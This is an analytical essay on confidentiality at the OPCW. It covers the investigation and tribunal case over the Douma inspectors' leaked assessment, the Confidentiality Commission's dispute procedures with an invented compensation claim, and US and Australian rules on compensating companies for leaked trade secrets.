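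Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector and chemical engineer, argued in a 15-page assessment that someone had more probably placed the cylinders by hand than dropped them from the air, which would support the claim that the attack was staged. On about 13 May 2019, the assessment appeared on the website of the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, which disputes the OPCW's findings. Two days later, the OPCW suspended Henderson, and security staff escorted him out of the building.

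### The investigation

Director-General Fernando Arias had first heard in March that the document might have left the Secretariat, according to the OPCW's *Remarks of the Director-General at the Briefing for States Parties* (2019). The formal investigation ran from July 2019 to February 2020. It covered Henderson and Brendan Whelan, a chemist who had helped write the mission's interim report and left the OPCW in August 2018. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) called them Inspector A and Inspector B to protect their right to due process, though many people already knew who they were.

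The Policy allows suspension only after a preliminary review, and the dates leave it unclear whether the review came before this suspension. The OPCW may have completed a quick review by 15 May or used another power under its staff rules, but its public report gives no date for the review.

The Deputy Director-General led the investigation with the help of two outside investigators, according to *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General* (Melono, 2020). Syria asked what legal basis the OPCW had for using outsiders, and how it would stop them from leaking information too. The Secretariat's reply, attached to *Note Verbal* (Permanent Mission of the Syrian Arab Republic to the OPCW, 2020), cited no specific rule that allowed the use of outsiders, but it described the safeguards. The investigators signed secrecy agreements, took security training and worked on encrypted laptops, and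 the OPCW kept all the evidence.

Hiring outsiders made the fact-finding more independent, but they assisted Melono, who reported to Arias. Arias was part of the dispute because he had decided where in the OPCW Henderson's assessment should go, and Whelan had written to him to protest the final report.

The investigators interviewed 29 people, including current and former staff and outsiders, and recorded the formal interviews when the witness agreed. They also reviewed documents and e-mails. Neither suspect gave evidence.

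### What the investigators found

According to the OPCW, Henderson contacted companies about the cylinders in July 2018 without permission, and the mission's team leader told him to stop approaching outsiders. In August he recruited university professors instead and told them they were working officially for the OPCW. He got written authorisation only in September, from a senior official who did not know about the team leader's order. Henderson had told the official that the professors would get only open-source material.

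He met the professors twice while on leave, gave them a USB drive, and exchanged drafts with them through his personal Gmail account. The investigators examined the drive and found documents and images that were classified as Highly Protected at the time. Henderson had also shown his assessment to at least seven Secretariat staff who had no need to know its contents.

The case against Whelan rested mainly on what he told OPCW staff after he left. He kept approaching them to discuss Highly Protected information about Douma, which some of them had no need to know. He also knew about Henderson's assessment before it appeared online, although Henderson finished it months after Whelan left.

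The publication of the assessment triggered an investigation, and the OPCW concluded that both men had committed serious breaches that were "deliberate and premeditated". It could not prove that either of them had sent the assessment to the website, and it punished them for other disclosures.

This result is not surprising. By Henderson's own account, the published copy was a review version with his handwritten notes on it. He had handed out review copies on paper, and the Secretariat's access logs can't track paper copies that an author hands out. Henderson refused to name the people who had seen his assessment, so the investigators did not have a complete list of suspects.

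Detection was also slow. Henderson was working with the professors by August 2018, about seven months before Arias heard of a possible leak. The document may have reached a government before it reached the public. Al-bab's *Denying the Obvious* compares it with a letter that Russia sent to the OPCW on 26 April 2019, and finds sentences that make the same points in the same order with slightly different words. Russian experts already believed that someone had placed the cylinders by hand, which could explain why the letter reached the same conclusion, but less easily why its sentences were so similar. The OPCW's public report does not mention the letter.

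The public version of the report also doesn't mention the larger leak that followed. In October 2019 a former inspector calling himself "Alex", whom al-bab identifies as Whelan, presented internal e-mails and drafts to a panel in Brussels. WikiLeaks published ten OPCW documents over the following months. These disclosures happened while the investigation was still open, and they appear far more serious than talking to former colleagues. The full version of the report may cover them, but the public version explains only a small part of the leaked material.

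### The inspectors' answer

Both men say they were raising scientific objections that the OPCW had suppressed. Henderson's written statement of January 2020 differs from the OPCW's account on several points. Russia's UN ambassador, Nebenzia, circulated the statement at the United Nations (*Cartas idénticas de fecha 4 febrero de 2020*, 2020).

| Question | The OPCW's account | Henderson's account |
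|---|---|---|
| Did he belong to the Fact-Finding Mission? | No, he gave it minor support from the command post in Damascus | Yes, the OPCW notified Syria that he was joining it, and he took part in five deployments to Douma |
| Could he use outside experts? | Only under an authorisation that he got late and by misleading an official | Yes, the Director of Inspectorate signed an authorisation |
| What did he give them? | A USB drive with Highly Protected material on it | A package of technical information, under an agreement on handling confidentiality |
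| Who read the assessment inside the OPCW? | At least seven people with no need to know | Mission members and a few trusted experts, on a need-to-know basis |

Henderson's claim that he was a team member has some support. The Permanent Mission of the Syrian Arab Republic to the OPCW said it had received a notification in April 2018 that listed him as one. Syria had an interest in saying so, but the OPCW could easily have denied sending the notification and did not do so in its reply. The investigators relied instead on the Fact-Finding Mission's internal mandates, which do not include his name. Whether he was a member matters little for the breach, because even a full member would have needed permission to give Highly Protected files to a university.

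The text of the authorisation matters more, but neither side quotes it. If the authorisation covered only open-source material, the files on the drive put Henderson in the wrong whatever his motives were. If it included arrangements for classified material, as his statement could be read to suggest, the OPCW shares the blame. The drive is still the strongest evidence in the case, since it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Henderson made his statement a few weeks before the OPCW published its findings, so he had not yet had a chance to answer them in detail.

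Much of Henderson's statement describes his attempts to object internally. He says the team leader told him to stop work, but that Arias's Chief of Cabinet later remarked, "I don't see why both studies can't be done". He took this as tacit approval. When he tried to submit the finished assessment in late February 2019, the team leader and the mission's new head refused to take it. He left it in the OPCW's secure archive on 28 February. The Chief of Cabinet told him by e-mail to take it out and "remove all traces, if any" of its delivery. The mission published its final report on 1 March.

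Over the following weeks, Henderson says, he met half a dozen senior managers, was refused a meeting with Arias, and drafted a memorandum to Arias that never reached him. He also gave a dossier to the Office of Internal Oversight, which told him months later that the matter was outside its scope. He wanted a closed meeting between the inspectors who had gone to Douma and those who wrote the final report, a technical comparison with the mission's own engineering experts, and an internal inquiry into how managers had run the work. He accepted that he might be wrong about the cylinders. He also rejected the word "whistleblower" in *Statement by Ian Henderson* (Henderson, 2020), a transcript of his remarks to a UN meeting that Russia had convened.

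Whelan (2026) gives a similar account. In March 2019 he wrote to Arias to complain that the final report left out the opinion of German military toxicologists, who had ruled out chlorine as the cause of the deaths. He got no answer. When he asked for a meeting in April, the Chief of Cabinet suggested that he write again instead. Arias replied in June, reminding him of his secrecy agreement. In August, Whelan e-mailed two former colleagues who had gone with him to consult the toxicologists. They forwarded the message to the Chief of Cabinet, who answered, "DG's instructions are to not engage with this person". Whelan says the OPCW notified him that same day that he was a suspect.

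The letters to Arias became part of the case against Whelan. According to *'Highly Protected'* (Maté, 2026), an article by a journalist who has campaigned for the two inspectors, the OPCW objected that the letters contained Highly Protected information from the toxicologists. Arias was presumably allowed to see that information, so the OPCW was probably objecting to how the letters were sent, or to Whelan's use of such material after he had left. But Whelan says the Chief of Cabinet had told him to put his concerns in a letter and post it.

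### The OPCW's reply

Arias told member states in May 2019 that Henderson's assessment pointed towards who was responsible for the attack, a question outside the mission's mandate. He had therefore instructed that Henderson submit it to the team that investigates responsibility. He also said that the mission had considered the information in it, and that three outside experts, working separately and with different methods, had all reached the conclusions in the final report.

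The argument about the mandate is only partly convincing. Whether a cylinder fell from an aircraft bears on who dropped it, but the mission had hired its own experts in ballistics, metallurgy and mechanical engineering to study the same cylinders. Arias also said that the mission kept a copy of the assessment, but Henderson says that the mission's leaders still had no access to it at the end of March.

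Arias was harsher after the investigation, saying the two men "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence" and had "manifestly incomplete information". The OPCW pointed out that the mission did most of its analysis in its last seven months, after both had stopped working on it. Whelan had also agreed in writing to the interim report. This weakens any complaint about that report, but not about the final one, which came out six months after he left.

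The OPCW told Syria that the investigators in the breach procedure had to decide whether staff had protected confidential information, and had not assessed whether that information was correct. This limit is sensible, because a document can be confidential whether or not it is accurate. But it meant that nobody in the process examined whether managers had dealt properly with the scientific objections.

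Al-bab, which is independent of the OPCW but has long argued against claims that rebels staged the attacks, examined the leaked papers closely in *The Douma chemical weapons investigation and the role of Ian Henderson* (2020). It concluded that the papers mostly fail to support the charge that managers ignored dissent, and that they contain many examples of staff criticisms that the mission accepted. The papers do show that Henderson had a serious dispute with his employer. Al-bab also found that Whelan's original draft was more cautious than his supporters claimed. The draft listed an incident unrelated to chemicals as one possible explanation of the deaths, and did not rule out a chemical attack.

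The Brussels panel reached the opposite conclusion. Its members, who included the OPCW's first Director-General, José Bustani, unanimously found "unacceptable practices" and the suppression of key evidence. But they relied on a presentation by one side and admitted they lacked the expertise to judge between the two engineering studies.

### The tribunal's ruling

Whelan is the former inspector who appealed against his censure to the International Labour Organization's tribunal. The OPCW had also barred him from working there again. The tribunal ruled in late 2025, but the ruling attracted little notice until the following April. The link on TRANSCEND Media Service identifies it as judgment 5122.

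Whelan won on procedure. *Whistleblower Vindicated*, a sympathetic account by Almassian, reports that the judges found the OPCW had not properly informed him of the charges.

The tribunal set aside the disciplinary decision of 2020 and another from 2022. It awarded Whelan 20,000 euros in damages and 2,000 euros in costs. Al-bab understood that the tribunal had also called for the OPCW to withdraw the investigation report, which was still on the OPCW's website in May 2026.

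The published accounts do not report any finding that Whelan had followed the confidentiality rules. A disciplinary decision can fail because the accused did not know the charges, even if the charges were true.

The judges did not rule on what happened in Douma, but Whelan argues that the OPCW admitted in its submissions to the tribunal that it had withheld critical evidence. In the passage that Maté quotes, the OPCW says only that information from the toxicologists was Highly Protected and did not appear in the public report. This confirms that the OPCW left the information out, but does not show why or whether including it would have changed the conclusion.

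The ruling makes Whelan's refusal to cooperate look more understandable. The OPCW invited him to The Hague at its own expense to comment on the draft report, and said that he set conditions its procedures did not allow. According to al-bab, he had answered an interview invitation with questions about the investigation's procedure and scope. If the OPCW had not properly told him the charges, at least some of those questions were reasonable.

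No ruling on a complaint by Henderson appears to be public. His case could turn out differently, because the evidence against him included a physical object and he was still on staff when he handed it over.

A government with a grievance about the leak could not have used an employment tribunal. Syria sent written questions to the Secretariat. It also proposed an open debate on Douma at a meeting of the Conference, but only six other countries voted for it, according to another chapter of al-bab's *Denying the Obvious*. The Confidentiality Commission had no part in the case, so the case gives no evidence of how a formal dispute between a member state and the OPCW would go.

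### The promised reforms

In February 2020 the OPCW announced several changes:

- extra confidentiality training, compulsory for all Secretariat staff;
- a yearly attestation by each staff member about their confidentiality obligations;
- a review of the Policy and the internal manual, including a comparison with six other international organisations;
- a review of the staff Code of Conduct, which might add new duties to protect information.

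It is unclear how much of this the OPCW carried out. Its annual report for 2020 describes staff training, which may have included the new programme. The review has not led to a new version of the Policy. It is also unclear whether staff now sign the attestations and what the OPCW learned from the six organisations.

The training would probably not have prevented this leak. Henderson and Whelan had each worked at the OPCW for more than a decade and led inspection teams, so they knew the rules. The attestations might help in a future disciplinary case, because a suspect who had signed one a few months earlier could hardly claim not to know the rules. But the announced measures were all about protecting information, and none gave staff a better way to challenge a finding.

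### Secrecy and dissent

The need-to-know rule makes internal dissent difficult. When a manager takes an inspector off an investigation, the inspector loses access to the evidence. If the inspector still disagrees with the result, the manager can truthfully reply that the inspector hasn't seen everything. Arias made this argument about both men, and he may well have been right. But they could not test it, and if later evidence did answer their objections, the rule kept them from seeing it and being persuaded.

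Secrecy also made it harder to persuade the public. According to al-bab, the mission summarised its experts' conclusions without explaining their reasoning, and merged witnesses' accounts into one narrative. It did so to protect the witnesses, and to shield the experts from outside pressure. This was a real concern, since the Netherlands had caught Russian agents trying to hack into the OPCW's wifi in April 2018. But it meant the OPCW was asking people to trust unnamed experts whose reasoning they could not read. Syria asked for the three expert reports with the names removed. That might have been a reasonable compromise, although in a small field a specialist's methods can reveal who wrote a report.

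The Brussels panel argued that the Convention gives inspectors a right to express differing observations. The Verification Annex allows these to be attached to an inspection report, but it is unclear whether this covers a fact-finding mission. It also may not have helped either man, since the OPCW says that Henderson was never a member of the mission and that Whelan had left before the final report.

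Henderson's own request for a closed technical meeting suggests a better solution. The OPCW could let any inspector who worked on an investigation submit a written scientific objection, classified at the same level as the evidence. A reviewer who had access to the whole file and had not helped write the report would answer the objection in writing before the report was published. Nothing would have to leave the Secretariat, and the inspector would at least know that somebody had considered the objection. If the inspector leaked anyway, the OPCW would have a much stronger case for punishing them.

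Under such a procedure, a government could encourage a friendly inspector to object to every unwelcome finding, and the existence of an objection might leak. A short deadline would limit the first problem, as would a rule that the reviewer can comment on a report but not block it. A leak would be harder to prevent, but it still seems less damaging than what happened over Douma, where the objections became public anyway and the OPCW spent years defending its handling of them.

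## The Confidentiality Commission and the question of compensation

The Director-General's investigation can establish who leaked a secret, but it does not compensate the secret's owner. A government dissatisfied with the result can take the dispute to the Confidentiality Commission. The Commission can estimate the damage and recommend a remedy, but it cannot make anyone pay unless the two sides have agreed to binding arbitration. A company seeking compensation therefore depends mostly on its own country's law.

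### Members and registry

The Commission has 20 members, four from each of the OPCW's five regions: Africa, Asia, Eastern Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Western Europe and other states. Any member state may nominate one of its citizens. Each regional group chooses four of its nominees, and the Conference appoints them. Under the OPCW's *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2013), members serve two-year terms and must take a break after three terms in a row.

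Members serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments. They may not hold another OPCW post or have any legal or financial tie to the organisation. Under the Policy, members should have backgrounds in fields such as dispute resolution, the chemical industry, data security and international law. Some members have still been close to government. In 2018 the Commission elected a former Romanian ambassador to the Netherlands as its chair, according to the OPCW (2018).

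The chair rotates among the regions every year, and the other four regions each provide a vice-chair. The rotation stops one region from dominating, but it could disrupt a long case. A member whose term expires may stay on until a case ends, but the rules do not extend the chair's one-year term.

The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague serves as the Commission's registry, which passes each claim to the other side and keeps the official record. The Conference appointed the Court, subject to an agreement between it and the OPCW, in the decision that approved the OPCW's *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (1997). The Court is an intergovernmental body founded in 1899, and by April 2023 it had provided registry support in 615 proceedings, according to its *PCA Response to Questionnaire* (2025).

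The agreement was in draft by August 1998, and the Commission asked for several changes (OPCW, *Report of the Second Meeting of the Commission*, 1998). It wanted the Court to hold all keys and access codes for the secure room, and a Commission member to audit how the Court protected the files. It also wanted the Court to restrict an employee's access if a party to the dispute objected to that person seeing its information, a veto that governments do not have over the Secretariat's own staff.

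### Who can bring a dispute

The Commission can hear three kinds of dispute.

| Dispute | Who starts it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Between a member state and the OPCW, over a breach that involves both | The state or the Director-General | An inspector leaks a plant's process settings |
| Any other confidentiality dispute that the Conference refers | The Conference, or the Executive Council on its behalf | Two governments quarrel over a leaked declaration and cannot agree where to take the case |
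| Between two member states that choose the Commission | Both states, by agreement | An official in one country sells a declaration from the other |

In 1997, on the Commission's advice, the Conference let the Executive Council refer disputes so that an urgent case would not require a special session.

A company whose secret has leaked cannot file a claim itself. It must persuade its government to bring the case, and the government may prefer to avoid a public quarrel with the OPCW or an ally. Once a case has begun, the company can ask to take part. The Commission may accept written or oral submissions from a third party that it thinks has a "substantial interest", and it passes these to both sides. The procedures do not require a government that wins money to share it with the company.

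A state usually has to wait for the Director-General's report before going to the Commission. Under the OPCW Policy, it must also have made all reasonable attempts to settle the matter through consultations.

### An invented claim

Suppose an inspector visits the imaginary thiodiglycol plant and later tells a foreign competitor the temperature and pressure settings that give the company its high yield. The Director-General reports that the inspector alone was to blame. The government thinks the Secretariat supervised its inspectors badly, and it wants the OPCW to admit this and pay for the company's losses.

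The procedures fix some of the intervals in the case. The dates on which mediation fails and the hearing ends are made up.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The registry serves the government's statement of claim on the OPCW |
| 31 March | The OPCW submits its statement of defence on the last permitted day, 30 days later |
| 21 April | The chair must have offered mediation, within 21 days of the defence |
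| 5 May | Both sides accept the mediator's proposals for the process |
| 20 May | The mediator must have met both sides, within 15 days of their acceptance |
| 31 August | Mediation fails |
| 31 October | The fact-finding hearing ends |
| 30 November | The Commission's final report is due, within 30 days of the hearing |

In its claim, the government must describe the breach, explain how the OPCW obtained the information, assess the damage and specify the remedy it wants. It calculates that the company has lost 100 tonnes of sales a year to the competitor, at a profit of $1,000 a tonne. It expects other firms would have discovered the settings within five years anyway, so it puts the total loss at $500,000.

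The chair forwards the claim to all members and recommends a timetable, a mediator and whether to meet. The recommendation takes effect unless at least 11 members object, so a few absent or undecided members cannot hold up the case.

In mediation, one or more of the Commission's own members find out what each side needs and suggest ways to settle. The government might drop its demand for money, for example, if the OPCW agreed to change how it supervises inspectors. The two sides would sign a written agreement and send it to the Commission within 20 days. The Commission would then certify that both had accepted it.

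If mediation fails, the next stage is fact-finding or conciliation. The Commission can hold a fact-finding hearing without the parties' consent, either as a whole or through a panel of five. Each side presents its case and has to prove the facts it relies on.

Conciliation requires both sides to agree. A panel of five Commission members suggests terms of settlement and explains its reasons. Each side may nominate one member of the panel, and the Commission appoints the rest. When Iran proposed changes to this rule in 1998, the Commission replied that a party could nominate its own citizen, because the purpose was to find a panel acceptable to both sides.

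The Commission has considerable powers to gather evidence. It can appoint independent experts, order measures to protect evidence at an inspection site, and require the parties to produce documents. It can also require the Director-General to open a new investigation or extend an old one. This last power is awkward when the OPCW is a party, because the Director-General would be investigating a claim while defending the OPCW against it.

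The final report must establish whether there was a breach, who was responsible, and the nature and amount of the damage. It also recommends a remedy and ways to prevent similar breaches. Any confidential details go in a separate classified annex. If a panel of five handled the case, its report stands unless two-thirds of the members voting reject it. All of this must fit within the 30-day deadline, which is tight.

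Neither side has to accept the recommendations, but each must reply by a date the Commission sets. If they do not settle, the Commission can refer the matter to the Conference, which supervises the OPCW and could decide to follow the recommendations. The Conference's 193 member governments fund the OPCW, so they would then be paying for one company's loss.

The Policy and the procedures set different majorities for the Commission's decisions when there is no consensus. The Policy requires two-thirds of all members, which is 14 votes. The procedures require two-thirds of those present and voting, which could be as few as ten votes if 14 members attended and all voted. A vote of 11 to three would therefore satisfy the procedures but not the Policy, and the losing party would certainly raise the point. The Policy probably prevails, because the Conference approves the procedures under it.

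The present rules also make the parties pay for the proceedings. The OPCW's *Report of the First Meeting of the Commission* (1997) had left it to the Conference to decide whether the parties or the OPCW should bear the costs. A government would have to consider whether a $500,000 claim that the OPCW could decline to pay was worth the expense.

### When arbitration is binding

Arbitration is the only procedure that can end in a binding decision, and both sides must agree to it. The Commission then appoints a panel of five in the same way as for conciliation. The panel decides the case and sends its decision to the Commission for certification.

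It is unclear whether a state can get a binding decision against the OPCW. Paragraph 2.12 of the Policy provides for binding arbitration only where "two disputing States Parties" agree to it as a condition of referring the dispute and give their explicit consent. Rules 38 to 40 of the procedures are broader. Rule 38 applies whenever "the parties" have agreed. Under Rule 39, the panel must use one of two sets of Permanent Court of Arbitration rules, one for disputes between two states and the other for disputes involving international organisations and states.

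The reference to international organisations would make little sense if the OPCW could never be a party. The Conference also approved the procedures, and nothing in paragraph 2.12 expressly forbids arbitration with the OPCW. So a state and the OPCW can probably agree to arbitrate. But the loser could argue that the Policy gives the Commission no power to bind it. That argument is strong enough that a careful government would want a separate written agreement before arbitrating. The OPCW would probably need the Executive Council's approval to sign one.

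The OPCW's *Amendments to the Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2022) left the question open. The amendments only updated cross-references to the Policy.

The rules for disputes between two states are clear, but a government accused of leaking another country's secrets has little reason to accept binding arbitration after the leak. It would be more likely to agree beforehand, when neither government knew which would be the victim.

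### The OPCW's exemption from liability

Under paragraph 22 of the Annex, the OPCW is not liable for breaches of confidentiality by members of the Secretariat. In the invented case, the Commission could find that the inspector caused $500,000 of damage, and the OPCW would still owe the government nothing. The OPCW could choose to pay anyway, or the Commission could recommend a remedy that costs less, such as an apology or better supervision.

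The exemption protects the OPCW's budget. A single process secret could be worth a great deal to a large chemical company, and compensation for its disclosure would come from member states, including the company's own. Governments might also exaggerate their companies' losses if the OPCW had to cover them. But the OPCW has less reason to prevent leaks if someone else always bears the loss. It still has to worry about its reputation, since governments that stop trusting it will show its inspectors less.

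The exemption protects the OPCW, not the inspector, who could still be personally liable if the Director-General waived immunity. It also does not protect a member state whose officials leak information.

Leaks that no staff member committed are harder to classify. If hackers stole a file from the Secretariat, a government could argue that the OPCW had failed in its duty to take "every precaution" and that the exemption from liability in paragraph 22 does not apply. The OPCW could answer that a careless employee had left the file exposed, which would bring the case under the exemption and leave the OPCW better off financially than if no employee had been at fault.

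The Commission's hearings are another possible source of leaks. In 1998 the Commission considered what would happen when its chair invited outsiders to a meeting. In its view, the OPCW "would be deemed to be responsible" because the chair acts for a body of the Conference. A leak by one of these outsiders might fall outside paragraph 22, since they are not members of the Secretariat.

Even then, a company could not easily sue the OPCW in a national court, because the OPCW has privileges and immunities there. The Secretariat considers these necessary for its work.

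The expert group that drafted the Policy left open who should compensate companies. The Preparatory Commission for the OPCW recorded the group's suggestion that bilateral agreements between the OPCW and individual states could settle the question, and the current Policy still allows this.

### Claims against the United States

The United States made itself liable for leaks by OPCW staff. Its October 1998 law implementing the Convention lets companies sue the US government over such leaks (22 U.S.C. § 6713).

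The main route is a claim that the government has taken private property, for which the US Constitution requires just compensation. An OPCW inspector is not a US official, so an ordinary claim of this kind would probably fail. US law avoids this by treating inspectors' actions under the Convention as actions by the United States for a public purpose. Claims go to the Court of Federal Claims, though district courts can also hear those of up to $10,000.

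A company must notify the US National Authority, which is part of the State Department, at least a year before it files suit. If it files early, the court suspends the case until the year is up. During that year the National Authority has to pursue whatever diplomatic and other remedies it considers appropriate, including those under the Convention. An American company's complaint could reach the Commission this way.

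The law makes the company wait only a year before going to court, which may not be long enough. The hypothetical claim took nine months from the day the registry served it, and the Director-General's investigation comes before that. If the investigation took more than three months, the company could go to court before the Commission had reported.

In court, the company must first present a prima facie case that an OPCW official or inspector divulged or took its proprietary information without authorisation. The government then has to disprove the claim. In deciding whether the company has done enough, the court considers, among other things:

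- the value of the information;
- whether it was available elsewhere;
- how far it rests on patents, trade secrets or other intellectual property;
- its significance;
- whether the technology emerged elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection.

The last factor lets a company rely on circumstantial evidence. The company will rarely have direct proof that an inspector disclosed a secret, but it can show, for example, that a competitor started using the same unusual settings 18 months after the inspector's visit. This evidence is weaker if several firms were already working on the same improvement.

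Shifting the burden of proof also helps the company, because the evidence about what inspectors did afterwards is mostly in The Hague and the company cannot demand the Secretariat's access logs. The US government can request an investigation and receive the full report, but it has a conflict of interest. For a year the State Department is supposed to help the company find out what happened, and then the government becomes the defendant. If the investigation uncovers strong evidence of a leak, that evidence will support the company's claim against the government.

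A company can also sue for damages in a district court if an OPCW or US official has committed a tort (a civil wrong such as trade secret theft). The one-year notice and the shift in the burden of proof do not apply to tort claims under section 6713, so a tort claim may be quicker but harder to win. The government cannot invoke sovereign immunity, a state's usual protection from lawsuits, against either kind of claim.

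The law covers leaks by employees of the OPCW or the U.S. government, but not by officials of other governments. If a foreign ministry receives an American company's declaration from the Secretariat and sells it, no OPCW employee has done anything wrong, so the company would have to sue under other laws or rely on diplomacy.

The U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of information* section also generally exempts confidential business information that the government acquires under the Convention from freedom-of-information requests, which competitors could otherwise have used to ask for it.

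### Getting the money back

US policy is to recover whatever the government pays out. If an inspector acted on a foreign government's orders and that government refuses to reimburse the United States, the Attorney General can sue it in a US court. The Attorney General can also go to an international tribunal or the courts of the inspector's home country. These claims could be hard to win, because the foreign government would probably argue that another country's courts have no authority over it.

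The law also imposes sanctions, which the government can suspend if the target pays full compensation.

| Target | When sanctions apply | Minimum length | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW staff | A court has held the United States liable for what the person did or failed to do | Ten years | Blocked assets; no loans from US banks |
| Foreign people and companies | They knowingly helped or encouraged the leak | Ten years | The same |
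| Foreign governments | The President finds persuasive information that they knowingly helped or encouraged it | Five years | No arms sales; no economic or military aid; no landing rights for airlines |

The President can waive the sanctions on a foreign government for national security reasons, but the law provides no such waiver for individuals and companies.

The sanctions on OPCW staff are surprisingly harsh because they do not require intent. An inspector who loses a notebook could have their assets blocked for ten years if a US court awards the plant's owner compensation. This might make inspectors more careful with notebooks, but also less willing to take notes or ask difficult questions at American plants. Some of the penalties are also poorly suited to individuals, such as a ban on buying American weapons, which would hardly affect a chemist.

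A separate visa ban targets deliberate leaks. It covers OPCW staff who wilfully disclosed a secret, if the disclosure caused a financial loss for which the United States was held liable. It also covers people who traffic in American companies' secrets and senior figures in firms involved in a leak. The ban extends to their spouses and minor children, whether or not they were involved.

### Australia's approach

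Australia avoided this kind of liability in its *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994* (Federal Register of Legislation, 1994). Under section 103, nothing in the Act makes Australia liable for what the OPCW or its inspectors do or fail to do when they carry out the Convention there. The Act has a section on compensation for damaged electronic equipment, but none for leaked secrets.

Section 103 only prevents the Act itself from creating liability, so a company could still try to sue under other Australian law. But it would have to find a rule that made the government responsible for an international inspector's behaviour, whereas the American law already includes one.

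Australia relies more on punishment. Officials and consultants who disclose information about a company's affairs without authorisation face up to two years in prison, but this would not compensate the company. The secrecy section names the department's officers, the staff and consultants of the national chemical weapons office, and Australia's own inspectors. It does not name OPCW inspectors, so it would not normally apply to the inspector in the invented case.

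### What a company could recover

Suppose the invented company is American and its loss is $500,000.

| Possible source of money | What the company must show | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The OPCW | The company has no claim to bring | Paragraph 22, the OPCW's immunity and the rule that only states can file |
| The inspector | That the inspector leaked the secret and caused the loss | Immunity, unless the Director-General waives it, and the inspector's ability to pay |
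| The US government, for taking property | A prima facie case that the inspector divulged or took the settings without authorisation | A year's delay and doubts about where the leak came from |
| The US government, for a tort | That the inspector committed a recognised civil wrong that caused the loss | The full burden of proof |
| The foreign competitor | That it obtained or used the settings as a result of the inspector's tort | Enforcing a US judgment abroad |

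The claim for taking property looks like the company's best option. The company would first have to prove that the settings were secret and valuable, perhaps with records of the research that produced them and its employees' confidentiality agreements. It would then have to connect the inspector to the leak. The list of documents and photographs from the inspection could show that the inspector had seen the settings, and sales data could show when the competitor's costs fell.

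The government would look for another explanation. The 1992 survey of American companies found that employees are often involved in thefts of business secrets, so the government might show that the competitor had hired one of the plant's engineers. The burden of proof matters most in a case like this. If both explanations are equally likely once the company has made its prima facie case, the company should win.

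The company might not get the full $500,000. US courts usually base just compensation on the property's market value, here roughly what a buyer would have paid for the secret before the leak. The company estimated its lost profits, which are easier to claim in a tort case. It could bring both claims but should not expect to collect twice for the same loss.

The law also gives American companies a right to sue foreign firms that received or used their secrets. This right covers leaks by US officials and members of inspection teams, but not leaks by an OPCW analyst who worked only in The Hague. If an analyst was responsible, the company could still claim against the US government but would need another law to sue the foreign firm. A judgment against a foreign firm is worth most if the firm has property in the United States that a court can seize.

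An Australian company with the same loss would have a much weaker case. It could sue the competitor under ordinary laws on trade secrets or confidential information, if a court had jurisdiction. It could also ask its government to take the case to the Commission. But if the inspector had immunity and no court had jurisdiction over the competitor, the company would probably have to bear the $500,000 loss itself.

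It seems fairer for taxpayers to cover a company's proven loss than for the company to bear it alone, because the whole country benefits from the ban on chemical weapons. The government also has more control over OPCW inspectors, since it joined the Convention and can object to individual inspectors before they arrive, while the company has to accept whoever comes. The American law makes taxpayers cover the loss without requiring the OPCW to pay. Australia's rule is still defensible, because its government does not choose or supervise the inspectors and could face large claims for something it did not do.

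## Why no dispute is known to have reached the Commission

Australia would apparently be the first government to bring a case to the Commission if it took its company's loss there. In May 2016, after the Commission's eighteenth meeting, the OPCW stated that the Commission had "yet to be called upon" since its creation in 1997. Later statements are less explicit but still treat a case as a future possibility. The Deputy Director-General considered the members well equipped to act "if called upon", according to the OPCW (2018), and Melono used the same phrase in 2024. The OPCW's text for the following meeting, which a blog reposted as *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), describes the kinds of dispute the Commission may hear but mentions none that it has heard.

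### How far the record reaches

Even a secret dispute should be counted, because under rule 49 of its procedures, which the OPCW last amended in 2022, the Commission must tell the Conference every year how many disputes it received, how many it resolved and how long its reports took. But the OPCW documents page for the Commission lists meeting reports only for 1997 and 1998. Later reports exist, since the 2022 decision cites one dated 9 September 2022. Without them, the firm evidence ends in 2016, and a small dispute that the parties settled quietly after that could have gone unnoticed.

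The 2022 amendments are weak evidence that no dispute had reached the Commission. The Conference revised the Policy in November 2017, but the Commission's procedures kept citing the old paragraph numbers for five years. They cited paragraphs 3.2 and 3.3 for the principles of mediation, which had moved to 2.8 and 2.9. A dispute would probably have exposed the mistake sooner.

### What the Commission does instead

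The Commission meets about once a year, and all six items about it on the OPCW news page announce the election of a chair. According to the OPCW, members at the 1998 meeting attended a day-long workshop on dispute resolution and a security briefing, and toured the OPCW's new building. In 2016 they practised handling a dispute between two member states, or between a member state and the Secretariat, and in 2018 they ran another simulation.

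The 2024 exercise covered conciliation and arbitration. Staff from the Permanent Court of Arbitration helped with the mock case for the first time, although the Court had agreed to serve as the Commission's registry in 1998.

Practice with mock cases matters because the Commission's membership changes quickly and no member has handled a real case there. Nine of the 20 members were new in 2023, a record according to the OPCW (2024). But a mock case can only teach members what to do once both sides have agreed to conciliation or arbitration. It can't show whether the two sides in a real dispute would agree, which is more doubtful.

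### Counting breaches

Confidentiality incidents have occurred, even though no dispute is known to have reached the Commission. The OPCW (2025) publishes the number of incidents that became breaches, along with its annual targets. Its annual reports for 2023 and 2024 also give the number of incidents that came from handling errors by member states.

| Year | Breaches | Target | Share in the highest impact band | Handling errors by member states |
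|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14 | 15 or fewer | 0% | No figure |
| 2023 | 26 | 15 or fewer | 4% | 25 |
| 2024 | 23 | 14 or fewer | 4% | 10 |

That makes 63 breaches in three years. Four percent of 26 and of 23 both round to one, so there was one serious breach in 2023 and one in 2024. The OPCW has not published what leaked in either case, whose information it was or who was responsible.

The OPCW credited training for the drop in member states' errors in 2024. Many of these errors involved governments sending confidential material to the Secretariat by insecure means. But the total number of incidents fell by only three. If both documents count incidents in the same way, breaches with other causes rose from one to 13. The OPCW does not explain the increase. Staff may have had more rules to break because the Secretariat's new classification policy took effect that year, or better network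 monitoring may have caught mistakes that previously went unnoticed. The Secretariat may also have become more careless.

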